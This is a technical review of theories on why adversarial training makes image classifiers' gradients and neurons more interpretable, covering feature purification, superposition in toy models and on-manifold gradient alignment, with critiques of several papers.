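The patterns are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and there are as many of them as the input has dimensions. The list z, called the code, gives the amount of each pattern in the input. It is sparse, which means that only about k of its d entries differ from zero, with k smaller than √d. A non-zero entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size lies between 1/√k and 1. Without the noise, an input has a length of about 1. The label depends on the code:

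y = sign of (c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … + c_dz_d)

The numbers c₁ to c_d are all roughly the same size, so every pattern matters about equally. Unlike the data of Tsipras and colleagues, these inputs contain no single strong feature that a classifier could rely on.

The argument for applying this model to images is that each photograph contains only a few of the many possible edges, textures and shapes. Researchers have long modelled images, speech and text this way. Allen-Zhu and Li also report rebuilding CIFAR-10 images from about 4% of the first-layer features of an adversarially trained network.

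A linear classifier can compute the label score from x by giving each pattern M_j the weight c_j. Without noise, it makes no mistakes. But an attacker can add a small amount of every pattern, with each sign chosen to push the score toward the wrong label. If every c_j is 1 or −1, a change of length ε spread evenly over all d patterns moves the score by ε√d. With 10,000 patterns, a change of length 0.01 moves the score by 1, which is about the size of a typical score.

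A classifier with thresholds is much more robust. It measures the amount of each pattern and counts anything below about 1/(2√k) as zero. Traces of absent patterns then have no effect, so the attacker has to alter the k patterns that are present, which takes a change of length about 1/√k. For k = 30 that is 0.18, or 18 times the length that defeats the linear classifier. Allen-Zhu and Li note that no classifier can do fundamentally better on these data.

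A two-layer network can apply such thresholds. Each neuron multiplies the input by its weights, subtracts a threshold and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. In Allen-Zhu and Li's network, every neuron has a mirror image that handles negative amounts, and the output is the sum over all neurons. A network with one neuron for each pattern would be both accurate and robust, but ordinary training doesn't produce one.

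### How ordinary training adds the mixture

The weights start out small and random. By chance, some neurons are slightly better aligned with one pattern than with the rest, and during training this alignment grows faster than the others. Allen-Zhu and Li compare these neurons to winning lottery tickets. Every pattern has at least one such neuron while accuracy is still near 50%.

The loss then begins to fall, and a second process sets in. Gradient descent moves the weights in directions that agree with the label on average. One of these is the sum c₁M₁ + … + c_dM_d, the weight vector of the linear classifier. Apart from noise, its product with any input equals the label score and so has the correct sign. Each update therefore adds a little of this sum to the neurons, and their weights approach

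w ≈ c_jM_j + (k/d) · (sum of c_iM_i over all other patterns i)

This formula leaves out constant factors and very small powers of d. Its first term is the neuron's main feature. Allen-Zhu and Li call the second term a "dense mixture" because it contains nearly every pattern, each with a tiny weight. The formula holds for a large group of neurons, while others may have a few main features.

Each natural input contains only a few patterns, so it hardly activates the mixture. The mixture does almost no harm to accuracy on unaltered data, so ordinary training does not remove it. It would accumulate even if every neuron started out as exactly one pattern. Overfitting is not the cause, since the theorem holds with unlimited training data and a penalty on large weights.

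### An illustration with 10,000 patterns

The numbers in this example are not from the paper. Suppose a neuron gives its main pattern a weight of 1 and each of the 9,999 other patterns a weight of 0.01. An input contains ten of those other patterns, each of size 1 and with a random sign. Each shifts the neuron's response up or down by 0.01. The shifts partly cancel, so their total is typically about 0.01 × √10 ≈ 0.03. The main pattern, when present, contributes 1.

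An attacker now adds 0.005 of each of the 9,999 patterns to the input. This change has a length of 0.005 × √9,999, or about 0.5, compared with 3.2 for the input itself. It shifts the neuron's response by 9,999 × 0.005 × 0.01, which is also about 0.5 and some 16 times the shift caused by the ten real patterns.

The attacker could have achieved the same shift by adding 0.5 of the main pattern, so the mixture does not make a single neuron much more vulnerable. The damage comes from all the neurons sharing nearly the same mixture. If ten neurons are active, one change along the mixture moves each of them by 0.5 and the network's output by 5. Without mixtures, the attacker must divide the same budget among ten different main patterns, which moves each neuron by 0.16 and the output by 1.6.

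The weight of 0.01 is too large. With 10,000 patterns and k = 30, the formula gives weights of about 0.003, so the mixture has a length of about 0.3. A change of length ε along the mixture moves each of the 30 active neurons by 0.3ε and the output by 9ε. The output is typically about 1, so a change of length 0.11 can reverse the answer, compared with 0.18 for a network without mixtures.

The harmful direction depends on the data and the label but not on a network's starting weights, so the same change should fool independently trained networks. Ilyas and colleagues attributed such transfer to shared non-robust features, but a shared mixture would also cause it.

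### What adversarial training changes

In the theorem on adversarial training, the network starts from its ordinarily trained weights and then trains on attacked inputs, with an ℓ2 budget slightly below 1/√k. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the following hold with high probability:

- The network becomes almost perfectly accurate against the attack used in training. This is true of any attack algorithm that respects the budget and meets a mild smoothness condition.
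- If that attack is a single step along the gradient, the network classifies almost every input correctly under any change within the budget.
- The weights change only locally. The sum of their squared changes is a vanishing fraction of the sum of the squared weights.

Attacked inputs contain far more of the mixture direction than natural ones do, so the mixture raises the loss during robust training, and gradient descent tends to shrink it. The proof compares the network with a copy that lacks the small parts of the weights. The copy gives nearly the same outputs on attacked inputs as the original network gives on unaltered ones. It therefore has a low loss under attack, and because its weights are close to the original's, gradient descent can reach a similar loss without moving the weights far.

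For every attack algorithm, robust training is guaranteed to make the network accurate against that algorithm while changing the weights only slightly, but it is not guaranteed to remove the mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a network can resist a weak attack and still keep some of its mixture. With the gradient-step attack, robustness to all changes within the budget implies that the mixture no longer affects the output much, though the weights need not match the dictionary exactly.

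The result also assumes that the network has only two layers, that training adjusts only the first layer's weights, and that the thresholds rise on a fixed schedule. In practice, adversarial training usually starts from random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li expect, but do not prove, that it then avoids the mixture from the outset. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the starting point made little difference. Accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 was 61.9% when training started from ordinarily trained weights and 61.4% when it started from random weights.

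The number of active patterns, k, must also fall within a narrow range. An attack along the mixture needs a length of about √d/k², where d is the total number of patterns, and this is less than 1/√k only if k exceeds the cube root of d. The proof that adversarial training works requires k to be below about d^0.4. If we ignore constant factors, k must lie between about 22 and 40 when there are 10,000 patterns. Outside this range, the theorems do not establish that adversarial training beats ordinary training. A similar theorem covers ℓ∞ attacks, with an added condition on the dictionary.

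Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that linear classifiers, polynomials of fixed degree and the neural tangent kernel (a simplified network whose features stay as they were at random initialisation) cannot become robust on these data. Even where a linear classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs, all of these simpler learners misclassify about half the inputs under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of only 1/k¹⁰⁰. An adversarially trained two-layer network withstands a budget of about 1/k^1.76. The simpler learners fail because they can't set small signals to zero. Linear models like those of Tsipras and colleagues can therefore show how training reweights fixed features, but not how the features themselves become cleaner.

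### How purification differs from selection

In the selection models, such as Li and Li's, adversarial training changes which patterns a network relies on. In *Feature Purification*, each neuron keeps its main feature, and adversarial training changes only the weak part of its weights.

The difference is partly a matter of description. The mixture direction correlates with the label, and an attacker can reverse that correlation with a tiny change, so it fits Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature. One could describe adversarial training as selecting against this one feature. The purification view is more specific, because it implies that each neuron's weight vector should point in nearly the same direction before and after adversarial training. Researchers can test this by measuring the angle between the two vectors in any network trained first normally and then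 adversarially.

The purification view also predicts that attacks on robust networks should consist of real feature directions. The most effective attack on an ordinary network adds a trace of nearly every pattern. A purified network does not respond to such traces, so an attacker has to strengthen or weaken the few patterns that the input contains. Allen-Zhu and Li's pictures from CIFAR-10 networks are consistent with this prediction. The selection view makes much the same prediction about robust networks, so the angle between old and new weights is a better way to distinguish the two views.

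### What the theory implies for visible features

The input gradient of this network is the sum of its active neurons' weight vectors. In the illustration, the ten main patterns are perpendicular, so they add up to a vector of length √10, or about 3.2. The ten mixtures all point in nearly the same direction, so they add up to a vector of length 10. The mixtures make up about 91% of the gradient's squared length, or 73% with the formula's proportions and k = 30. Removing them leaves a gradient that contains only the patterns present in the input.

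This gradient varies with the content of each input, as it does in robust image networks but not in the two-Gaussian model. The theory also fits Engstrom and colleagues' feature visualisations, since changing an image to excite a purified neuron would mainly add that neuron's pattern.

This view explains less about the recognisable images that researchers make by following the gradient. A neuron below its threshold contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so small steps mostly strengthen or weaken patterns already in the image. Turning a picture of one class into a convincing picture of another would also require adding new patterns.

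The theory does not require the patterns to look meaningful. For ℓ2 attacks, the theorems hold for any set of perpendicular patterns. If the patterns were single pixels or looked like television static, a purified neuron would look like a dot or like static. Allen-Zhu and Li call the mixtures "visually meaningless" and argue that removing them brings visualisations closer to human concepts. A sum of thousands of unrelated patterns probably does look like noise. But the explanation of perceptual alignment also depends on a separate assumption, that the individual patterns in photographs look meaningful to people.

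Even if the assumption holds, the proof covers only neurons that act directly on the input. In an image network, such neurons might detect edges or patches of colour, but recognisable animals involve deeper layers. Allen-Zhu and Li report that purification also happens in deeper layers in their CIFAR-10 experiments, but leave the theory of deeper networks to future work. They also acknowledge that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity, so real mixtures may have properties other than density. An article from Microsoft Research, where Allen-Zhu worked, describes the findings as "still very provisional".

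### Later results on purification

In *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) show that purification does not depend on the details of gradient descent. They use nearly the same sparse data but study which networks achieve the lowest loss, regardless of how they were trained. Many of the two-layer networks they consider come close to the lowest possible loss on unaltered data, including some whose neurons each respond to several patterns. But in networks whose loss under attack is also close to its minimum, nearly every neuron responds to at most one pattern.

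A neuron that responds to several patterns becomes active when any one of them is present, and an attacker can then exploit the absent ones too. Xing and colleagues prove that the effect of an attack lies between a lower limit that grows as √k, where k is the number of patterns present in the input, and an upper limit that grows as √d, where d is the total number of patterns. With 10 patterns present out of 10,000, the limits differ by a factor of about 32. If every input contained every pattern, the limits would coincide and purification would bring no benefit. The result therefore depends on sparsity, as Allen-Zhu and Li's does, but it concerns a different kind of mixture, in which the patterns within a neuron have similar weights and none is dominant.

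Xing and colleagues extend the result to contrastive learning, in which a network learns without class labels to tell whether two noisy inputs share the same code. They also show that purified features can make a classifier for a new task robust, even if that classifier is trained without attacks.

On other data, ordinary training may not produce neurons with one main feature. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, study inputs that each consist of one of k perpendicular cluster centres plus noise. Each input is labelled only by which of two groups its cluster belongs to. They prove that gradient descent gives each neuron roughly the average of all the centres in its group. The resulting network is accurate on unaltered inputs, but the change needed to make it misclassify an input is about √k times smaller than for the best possible network.

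Such a neuron has no main feature to clean up. With five clusters in a group, the cosine of the angle between the average and any single centre is only 0.45, where 1 would mean the same direction. Moving from the average to one centre would therefore require a large change in the weights, whereas *Feature Purification* predicts a local one. Li and colleagues obtained robust networks without adversarial training by labelling each cluster separately, which led ordinary training to align each neuron with one centre. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained with ten labels also resisted attacks better than networks trained with two.

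The two theories may differ partly because of their thresholds. In Allen-Zhu and Li's network, the thresholds rise during training, which limits each neuron to a few patterns. In the averaging network, they stay near zero, so a neuron responds to every cluster in its group. Allen-Zhu and Li say that trainable thresholds would rise on their own if the noise were large enough. Experiments are needed to determine whether neurons in image networks resemble slightly impure features or broad averages.

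Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, use the mixture formula to argue that adversarial training can also prevent a network from learning some features. If a network already recognises most images of a class by one feature, learning a second initially adds that feature's unpurified mixture, which can increase the loss under attack. Adversarial training that starts from random weights would then change the list of features. The argument is weak because Zhou and Pei describe k as the number of classes, although it is the number of active patterns in the original formula, and because they support their key inequality with values they chose themselves.

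All of these results concern cases with enough dimensions to keep the features perpendicular. Allen-Zhu and Li deliberately chose perpendicular patterns to show that gradient descent creates mixtures even when no two features overlap. Their dictionary has no more patterns than the input has dimensions. A network that has to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, can't keep them all perpendicular, so some overlap would remain even if training added no mixture.

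## The view that robust training reduces overlap between stored features

A layer with two units has room for only two perpendicular directions, so if there are five features to store, it must leave three out or let some of their directions overlap. The overlap that comes with superposition causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up part of the others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs because few features are present at once, but an attacker can add a little of every overlapping feature. If adversarial training reduces the overlap, each response should depend on fewer unrelated features, and the network's gradients and neurons might become easier to recognise.

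*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks and linked it to adversarial examples in a short experiment. Three later papers build on its set-up. All four papers use artificial features, which let researchers measure the overlap between features directly.

### Five features in two dimensions

The network of Elhage and colleagues is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower layer. The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is absent, with the value 0, with probability S (the sparsity), and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

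h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The hidden layer h has m units, fewer than the n features. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction in which the hidden layer stores feature i. The model uses the transpose of W to reconstruct the features from h, with learned offsets b. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature i weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

When only feature j is present, with the value 1, the readout of feature i before the offset and the ReLU is the dot product Wᵢ·Wⱼ. If i and j are different features, this number is the interference between them. Without the ReLU, training balances two sums:

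loss ≈ Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ over i ≠ j of Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap more. In the linear version, storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the loss.

The ReLU reduces the harm from overlap because it removes negative interference. Suppose one hidden unit stores two features with the weights 1 and −1. If the first feature has the value 0.8 and the second is absent, the hidden unit has the value 0.8 and the two readouts are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the second into 0, which is correct. The network goes wrong only when both features are present and partly cancel, which rarely happens if they are sparse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, reports that in this case, as the features become sparser, a readout with a ReLU recovers almost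 all the variance of both, while any linear readout misses at least half of the variance of each.

Elhage and colleagues trained such a network with five features and two hidden units. When the features were always present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon.

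Their measure of superposition is the number of features per dimension:

features per dimension = ‖W‖²_F / m

The squared Frobenius norm ‖W‖²_F is the sum of the squared lengths of W's columns. A stored feature's column has length about 1 and a dropped feature's has length about 0, so the sum roughly counts the stored features. In the example, the measure is about 1 for the two perpendicular features, 2 for the opposite pairs and 2.5 for the pentagon.

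### How an attacker uses the overlap

The gradient of one pre-ReLU readout with respect to the input is a row of WᵀW. Without superposition, the row for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, 0, …), so only a change in that feature affects its readout. With superposition, the row looks more like (1, c, −c, c, …), where c is a small overlap, so an attacker can also change the readout by perturbing all the other features.

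In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and overlap by 0.31, while the others are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. The first feature's row is (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31), which has length 1.58. An attack of length ε along this row moves that feature's readout by 1.58ε, compared with ε if nothing overlaps. It also disturbs the other readouts, and the change across all five has length 2.5ε. For n unit-length directions spread evenly over m dimensions, the factors corresponding to 1.58 and 2.5 are √(n/m) and n/m. Vulnerability should therefore grow with the number of features per dimension, although the ReLU will block some of the damage.

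Elhage and colleagues tested this with an ℓ2 budget of 10% of the average input length. Attacks that followed the gradient worked badly on very sparse inputs, where most ReLUs output zero and pass no gradient back, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature from its row of WᵀW and used whichever did the most harm. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. More training data would not remove the weakness, because superposition is the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data.

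The contamination resembles the dense mixture in *Feature Purification*, but it has a different origin. Allen-Zhu and Li's features are all perpendicular, so a network can remove the mixture and keep every feature. Interference arises when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so removing it requires storing fewer features or using more dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that this would explain why robust networks are less accurate on unaltered data, but they were reluctant to guess how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are other good explanations.

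### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

The 2022 experiment mainly showed that superposition and vulnerability rise together. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, manipulated each to see whether the other changed. They used the same autoencoder with 100 equally important features and 20 hidden units, and kept the attack budget at 10% of the average input length.

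To vary superposition, they trained 30 networks on data of different sparsity, ranging from data with every feature present in every input to data with each feature present in a tenth of inputs. Networks trained on sparser data stored more features per dimension and were more vulnerable to attack. The attack added a little random noise to the input and then took one step along the gradient of the squared error. With the calculated attack of Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

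Sparsity changes the test inputs as well as the network, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of changing the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this side effect biases the comparison against their conclusion, because a sparse input leaves fewer ReLUs active for a gradient attack to exploit.

Their second intervention avoids the problem because it leaves the data alone. They trained new networks for 150,000 steps on a loss that gave equal weight to unaltered and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable than standard ones and stored fewer features per dimension. The average overlap between different features was about half as large. Elhage and colleagues had already tried adversarial training briefly and found that it reduced superposition, though removing all of it took attacks as large as 80% of the input length. Gorton and Lewis nevertheless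 believed they were the first to show that robustness influences superposition.

Overlap may have halved largely because robust networks store fewer features. If a network that stored all 100 features dropped 29 and left the others unchanged, about half of the pairs would disappear, and the average overlap over all pairs would halve. Gorton and Lewis also found that robust and standard networks trained at the same sparsity arranged their features in strikingly similar ways, which fits this explanation.

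Smaller weights could also lower both numbers. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that multiplying every weight by a constant can make the squared Frobenius norm arbitrarily large or small. Adversarial training penalises large weights in linear classifiers, and if it does the same here, the measure could fall without any feature disappearing.

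Two of Gorton and Lewis's results also suggest that vulnerability depends on more than the number of features per dimension. Vulnerability dipped sharply at the sparsity where networks arrange their features in opposite pairs, even though these networks use superposition. Robust networks also tended to be more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others, but they don't explain why opposite pairs would be among them. Part of the reason may be that the ReLU zeroes the readout of one member of a pair whenever the other is clearly present, which leaves an attacker fewer readouts to disturb.

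### A classification task with a known correct answer

An autoencoder has no classes, so its adversarial examples are only inputs that it reproduces badly. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier instead. Each input contains several numbers for every class, most of them zero, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. One can therefore recompute the correct class after an attack, and the attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

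The network first compresses the input into m dimensions and then calculates one score for each of k classes:

h = Wₑx

score of class c = w_c·h

Since m is smaller than k, the class directions w_c can't all be perpendicular. The networks still classified more than 95% of inputs correctly. The best attack from the true class s to a target class t follows in three steps:

1. A change δ to the input changes the hidden layer by Wₑδ.
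2. The lead of class t over class s is (w_t − w_s)·h, so it changes by (w_t − w_s)·Wₑδ, which equals δ·Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a δ of fixed length increases this lead the most when it points along Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The best change to a piece of evidence i is thus proportional to vᵢ·(w_t − w_s), where vᵢ is the direction in which the hidden layer stores that evidence. In the trained networks, the evidence for a class lay roughly along that class's own direction. If all class directions were perpendicular, the best attack would add evidence for t, remove evidence for s and leave the evidence for every other class unchanged. When the directions overlap, the best attack also changes the evidence for unrelated classes.

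Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that each store three classes in two dimensions. In both, class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1). In network A, class 3 lies halfway between them, along (1, 1)/√2, and the best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions (−1, 1, 0). In network B, class 3 lies along (1, −1)/√2 and the proportions are (−1, 1, −1.41), so the evidence for class 3 changes most, even though class 3 is neither the true class nor the target. An attack of a given length also increases the lead of class 2 about 1.4 times as much in network B as in network A. Both networks store 1.5 features per dimension, so two networks with equal superposition can differ in robustness.

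The team compared the formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. Adding a ReLU to the output made no difference in the two larger cases. In those cases, the similarity was still 0.86 and 0.79 for an attack that only estimates the gradient from the network's outputs.

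These figures are a weaker test of the theory than they appear. In a linear network, the gradient of the loss is a weighted combination of vectors Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s). When one rival class dominates, the gradient points almost exactly in the formula's direction, so an attack that follows it should match the formula whether or not the class directions overlap. The overlap appears only in the additional changes to unrelated classes.

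The results on transfer are more informative. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights and tried attacks made for one on another. They did this for three kinds of data:

- The pieces of evidence occurred independently of one another. Networks arranged their classes in quite different ways, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- The evidence for each class occurred together with that for a partner class. This partly fixed the arrangement, and 33% transferred.
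- The classes formed a ring, and neighbours on the ring often had evidence at the same time. Networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

A short proof explains the last case. If the directions in one network are a rotated copy of those in another, the dot products between directions are the same in both networks, and so are the best attacks. Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer to non-robust features that different networks share. With the first kind of data, however, the networks all learned the same features from the same distribution, and attacks still rarely transferred. At least in this task, networks must also arrange the features similarly for attacks to transfer reliably.

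Stevinson and colleagues then removed the superposition by giving the network as many dimensions as classes. It learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any budget they tested. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct one. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attacks with a budget of 0.2:

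| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy falls steeply along each row. It can be below 100% even where no attack succeeds, because the network misclassifies some inputs without any attack. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition causes the vulnerability and that extra dimensions help when the ratio of classes to dimensions is fixed. With one class per dimension, however, the network with five dimensions did worse than the one with two.

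Neither comparison varies the overlap alone. Making the number of dimensions equal to the number of classes means adding dimensions or removing classes. Moving along a row adds classes, and with more classes the second-highest class score tends to be closer to the highest, so a smaller change can reverse their order. A third experiment comes closer to isolating the overlap by forcing one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

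Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. They did not study how adversarial training changes the arrangement of features. Their results support the link between overlap and vulnerability, but the claim that robust training reduces overlap still depends on the autoencoder results.

### Which features robust training drops

In the single-author preprint *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so fewer features have to share the same space. This would connect the overlap view to the selection view. Dropping some features can make the others cleaner in a crowded layer, but not in Li and Li's model, where the features are perpendicular.

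Elimadi used Gorton and Lewis's network and training method, except that the data had 30 randomly chosen features with values multiplied by 6.0, which counted as robust, and 70 with values multiplied by 0.2, which counted as non-robust. A feature counted as dropped if its column in W was shorter than 0.01. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at each of the four sparsity levels tested (0.78, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90). At the two highest levels, a network with ordinary training dropped none.

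The 30-to-1 ratio between strong and weak features largely predetermines this answer. In Elimadi's data, a feature is present only if its random value exceeds the sparsity level. At a sparsity of 0.90, a weak feature that is present has a value between 0.18 and 0.20, and a strong one has a value between 5.4 and 6.0. The attack budget is 10% of the average input length, or about 0.9. An attacker can therefore change a weak feature by more than four times its normal size, but a strong one by only about a sixth of its size.

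The squared errors differ even more. A network that ignores a weak feature makes an error of at most 0.04 when the feature is present, or about 0.004 averaged over all inputs. If the network stores the feature faithfully, an attacker who uses the whole budget on it can cause an error of about 0.8. Ignoring a strong feature causes an average error of about 3, well above what an attack on it could add. Under attack, it is therefore worth storing only the strong features.

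This calculation does not involve overlap, so it gives the same reason to expect a network with 100 hidden units and no superposition to drop the weak features. Elimadi acknowledges that the result can be sensitive to the ratio. Repeating the experiment at many ratios, starting from equal strength, would show the ratio at which the network begins to drop weak features. The result for ordinary training should also be read with some caution, because the threshold of 0.01 is so low that a feature can count as stored when the network barely represents it.

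Elimadi's other experiment, which gave all 100 features the same strength, may be more informative about superposition. Adversarial training again made the network drop more features than ordinary training did. Elimadi again attributes this to distinct classes of features, but these data contain none, since every feature has the same distribution. A more likely reason is that each additional feature creates more overlap for an attacker to use. The effect has a limited range. Elimadi left out sparsity levels of 0.7 and below, where both kinds of training drop most features, and 0.98 and above, where both keep all of them.

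Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfere more than the kept ones, and interprets this as the reason for dropping them. But the printed formula uses WWᵀ, a 20 × 20 matrix that compares hidden units with one another. Comparing features requires WᵀW, which is 100 × 100. The text refers to features, so the mistake may be only in the formula.

Even with the right matrix, the comparison is hard to interpret. Elimadi rescaled the columns of W before comparing them, and a dropped feature's column is so short that its direction hardly affects the network. For the kept features, the overlaps with all other features summed to about −1, which Elimadi takes as a sign of opposite pairs. But any set of unit vectors that sums to zero gives the same total. In the pentagon, for example, the four overlaps of 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81 add up to −1.

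Adversarial training does not end superposition in the experiment with strong and weak features, because 30 features still share 20 dimensions. That is 1.5 features per dimension, compared with 5 if the network had stored all 100 at full length.

### From less overlap to clearer neurons and gradients

Gorton and Lewis list the legibility of robust networks among findings that superposition could explain. Without superposition, they write, neurons are less noisy and "can be monosemantic", meaning that each responds to a single feature. Less overlap makes such neurons possible but does not guarantee them. Suppose two hidden units store one feature along (1, 1)/√2 and another along (1, −1)/√2. The directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere, yet both units respond to both features. Shi and colleagues note more generally that rotating perpendicular features is enough to mix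 them within neurons.

The autoencoders used for adversarial training can't show whether that training makes neurons clearer. Their hidden layer has no ReLU, so rotating all the stored directions together doesn't change the output, and what a single unit responds to is arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, with ten features and five units. Each unit responded to one feature when features were present in at least half of the inputs, but every unit responded to several when features were present in only 5% to 8%. Clear neurons and low superposition went together, but sparsity caused the difference. Each network they displayed was also the best of 1,000 attempts. Neither Gorton and Lewis nor Elimadi trained the ReLU version adversarially.

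The theory applies more directly to gradients, which do not depend on how the hidden layer is rotated. In the autoencoder, we can calculate what share of a readout's gradient, measured by squared length, belongs to the feature being read. For features of length 1, this share equals what Elhage and colleagues call the feature's dimensionality. The share is 100% when features do not overlap, 50% in an opposite pair and 40% in the pentagon. If a layer of 20 units went from storing 100 evenly spread features to storing 30, the share would rise from 20% to 67%.

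This view also explains why following a robust network's gradient can produce recognisable images. *Feature Purification* has trouble explaining these images because the gradients in its model mostly contain patterns already in the image. In Stevinson and colleagues' linear classifier, the gradient includes the evidence for the target class even when the input contains none of it. Following the gradient removes the evidence for one class and adds the evidence for another. If the stored features overlap, it also changes the evidence for unrelated classes, which could look like noise in an image.

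Each feature in these models is one number in a list, so there is no image to look at. A gradient that contains a single feature would be recognisable only if that feature were a visible pattern in the pixels. Elimadi's result that the surviving features are the strong ones does not show that they would be visible. Strong patterns are often visible, but the barely noticeable checkerboard described earlier is also strong by an ℓ2 measure.

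The attacks in these experiments are also large compared with those used on image networks. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels in uniform mid-grey has an ℓ2 length of about 194, so the budget of 3 that Engstrom and colleagues used is about 1.5% of it. The autoencoders faced attacks of 10% of feature length, and superposition disappeared completely only at 80%. The two kinds of percentage are not strictly comparable, but the gap makes it doubtful that robust image networks are free of superposition. Researchers also disagree about whether adversarial training reduces superposition in these networks at all. Gorton and Lewis report indirect signs that it does, while Bereska and colleagues, using a different measure, found that it can increase the number of features when the task is simple and the network has spare capacity.

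## The view that robust gradients follow the directions in which real images vary

Selection, purification and reduced overlap all concern the features a network learns, but none explains why people can recognize those features. Srinivas and colleagues start with the images instead. Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixel values, most of which look like static. If a robust network reacts mainly to changes that turn one realistic image into another, its gradient consists mainly of such changes, and people will see image content in it.

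Researchers describe the set of realistic images as a data manifold, a smooth, curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A bent sheet of paper is similarly a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. At each image, the directions in which a tiny step stays on the surface form the tangent space. A step in one of these directions might lengthen an ear or darken the grass, while a step perpendicular to all of them leaves the manifold and usually looks like faint noise.

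Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues had already found, in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations* (2023), that a map of important pixels tended to look more meaningful the closer it lay to the tangent space. They estimated the tangent space with autoencoders on five datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to chest X-rays. Srinivas and colleagues then asked which networks have gradients that lie close to the tangent space.

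### Off-manifold robustness and on-manifold alignment

Let f(x) be a network's output for one class and g its gradient at the image x. Any change to the image splits into a part within the tangent space ("on") and a part perpendicular to it ("off"). To measure off-manifold robustness, Srinivas and colleagues add random noise u, equally strong in every direction, and compare the effect of its off-manifold part with the effect of the whole:

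relative off-manifold sensitivity = E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ]

A network is off-manifold robust if this ratio is small. To measure on-manifold gradient alignment, they calculate how much of the gradient's squared length points off the manifold:

off-manifold share of the gradient = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

The gradient is aligned if this share is small. Their first theorem states that the two ratios are equal when the noise is very small. The proof takes four steps:

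1. For small noise, the output changes by about g·u.
2. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average of (g·u)² is σ²‖g‖².
3. The off-manifold part of the noise can only act on the off-manifold part of the gradient, so the average of (g·u_off)² is σ²‖g_off‖².
4. Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ² and leaves ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖².

With larger noise, the result depends on how curved the manifold is, because a long step away from a strongly curved surface can land on another part of it. Srinivas and colleagues expect image manifolds to be smooth enough for the result to hold at somewhat larger noise levels.

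The theorem is exact, but both ratios describe the same property of the gradient, so neither causes the other. The theorem doesn't explain why robust training would give a network this property.

### An example with three coordinates

Suppose each input has three coordinates. The first is a signal, which is positive in one class and negative in the other. The second is a distractor, a random number unrelated to the class. The third is always zero. The data manifold is then the plane of the first two coordinates.

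A linear classifier with the gradient (1, 0, 0) outputs the signal and makes no mistakes. A classifier with the gradient (1, 0, 5) gives the same outputs on the data, because the weight of 5 always multiplies a zero, but 25/26 (96%) of its gradient's squared length comes from the component off the manifold. If the signal is 1, an attacker can change this classifier's answer by lowering the third coordinate by slightly more than 0.2. With the gradient (1, 0, 0), the attacker has to lower the signal by more than 1.

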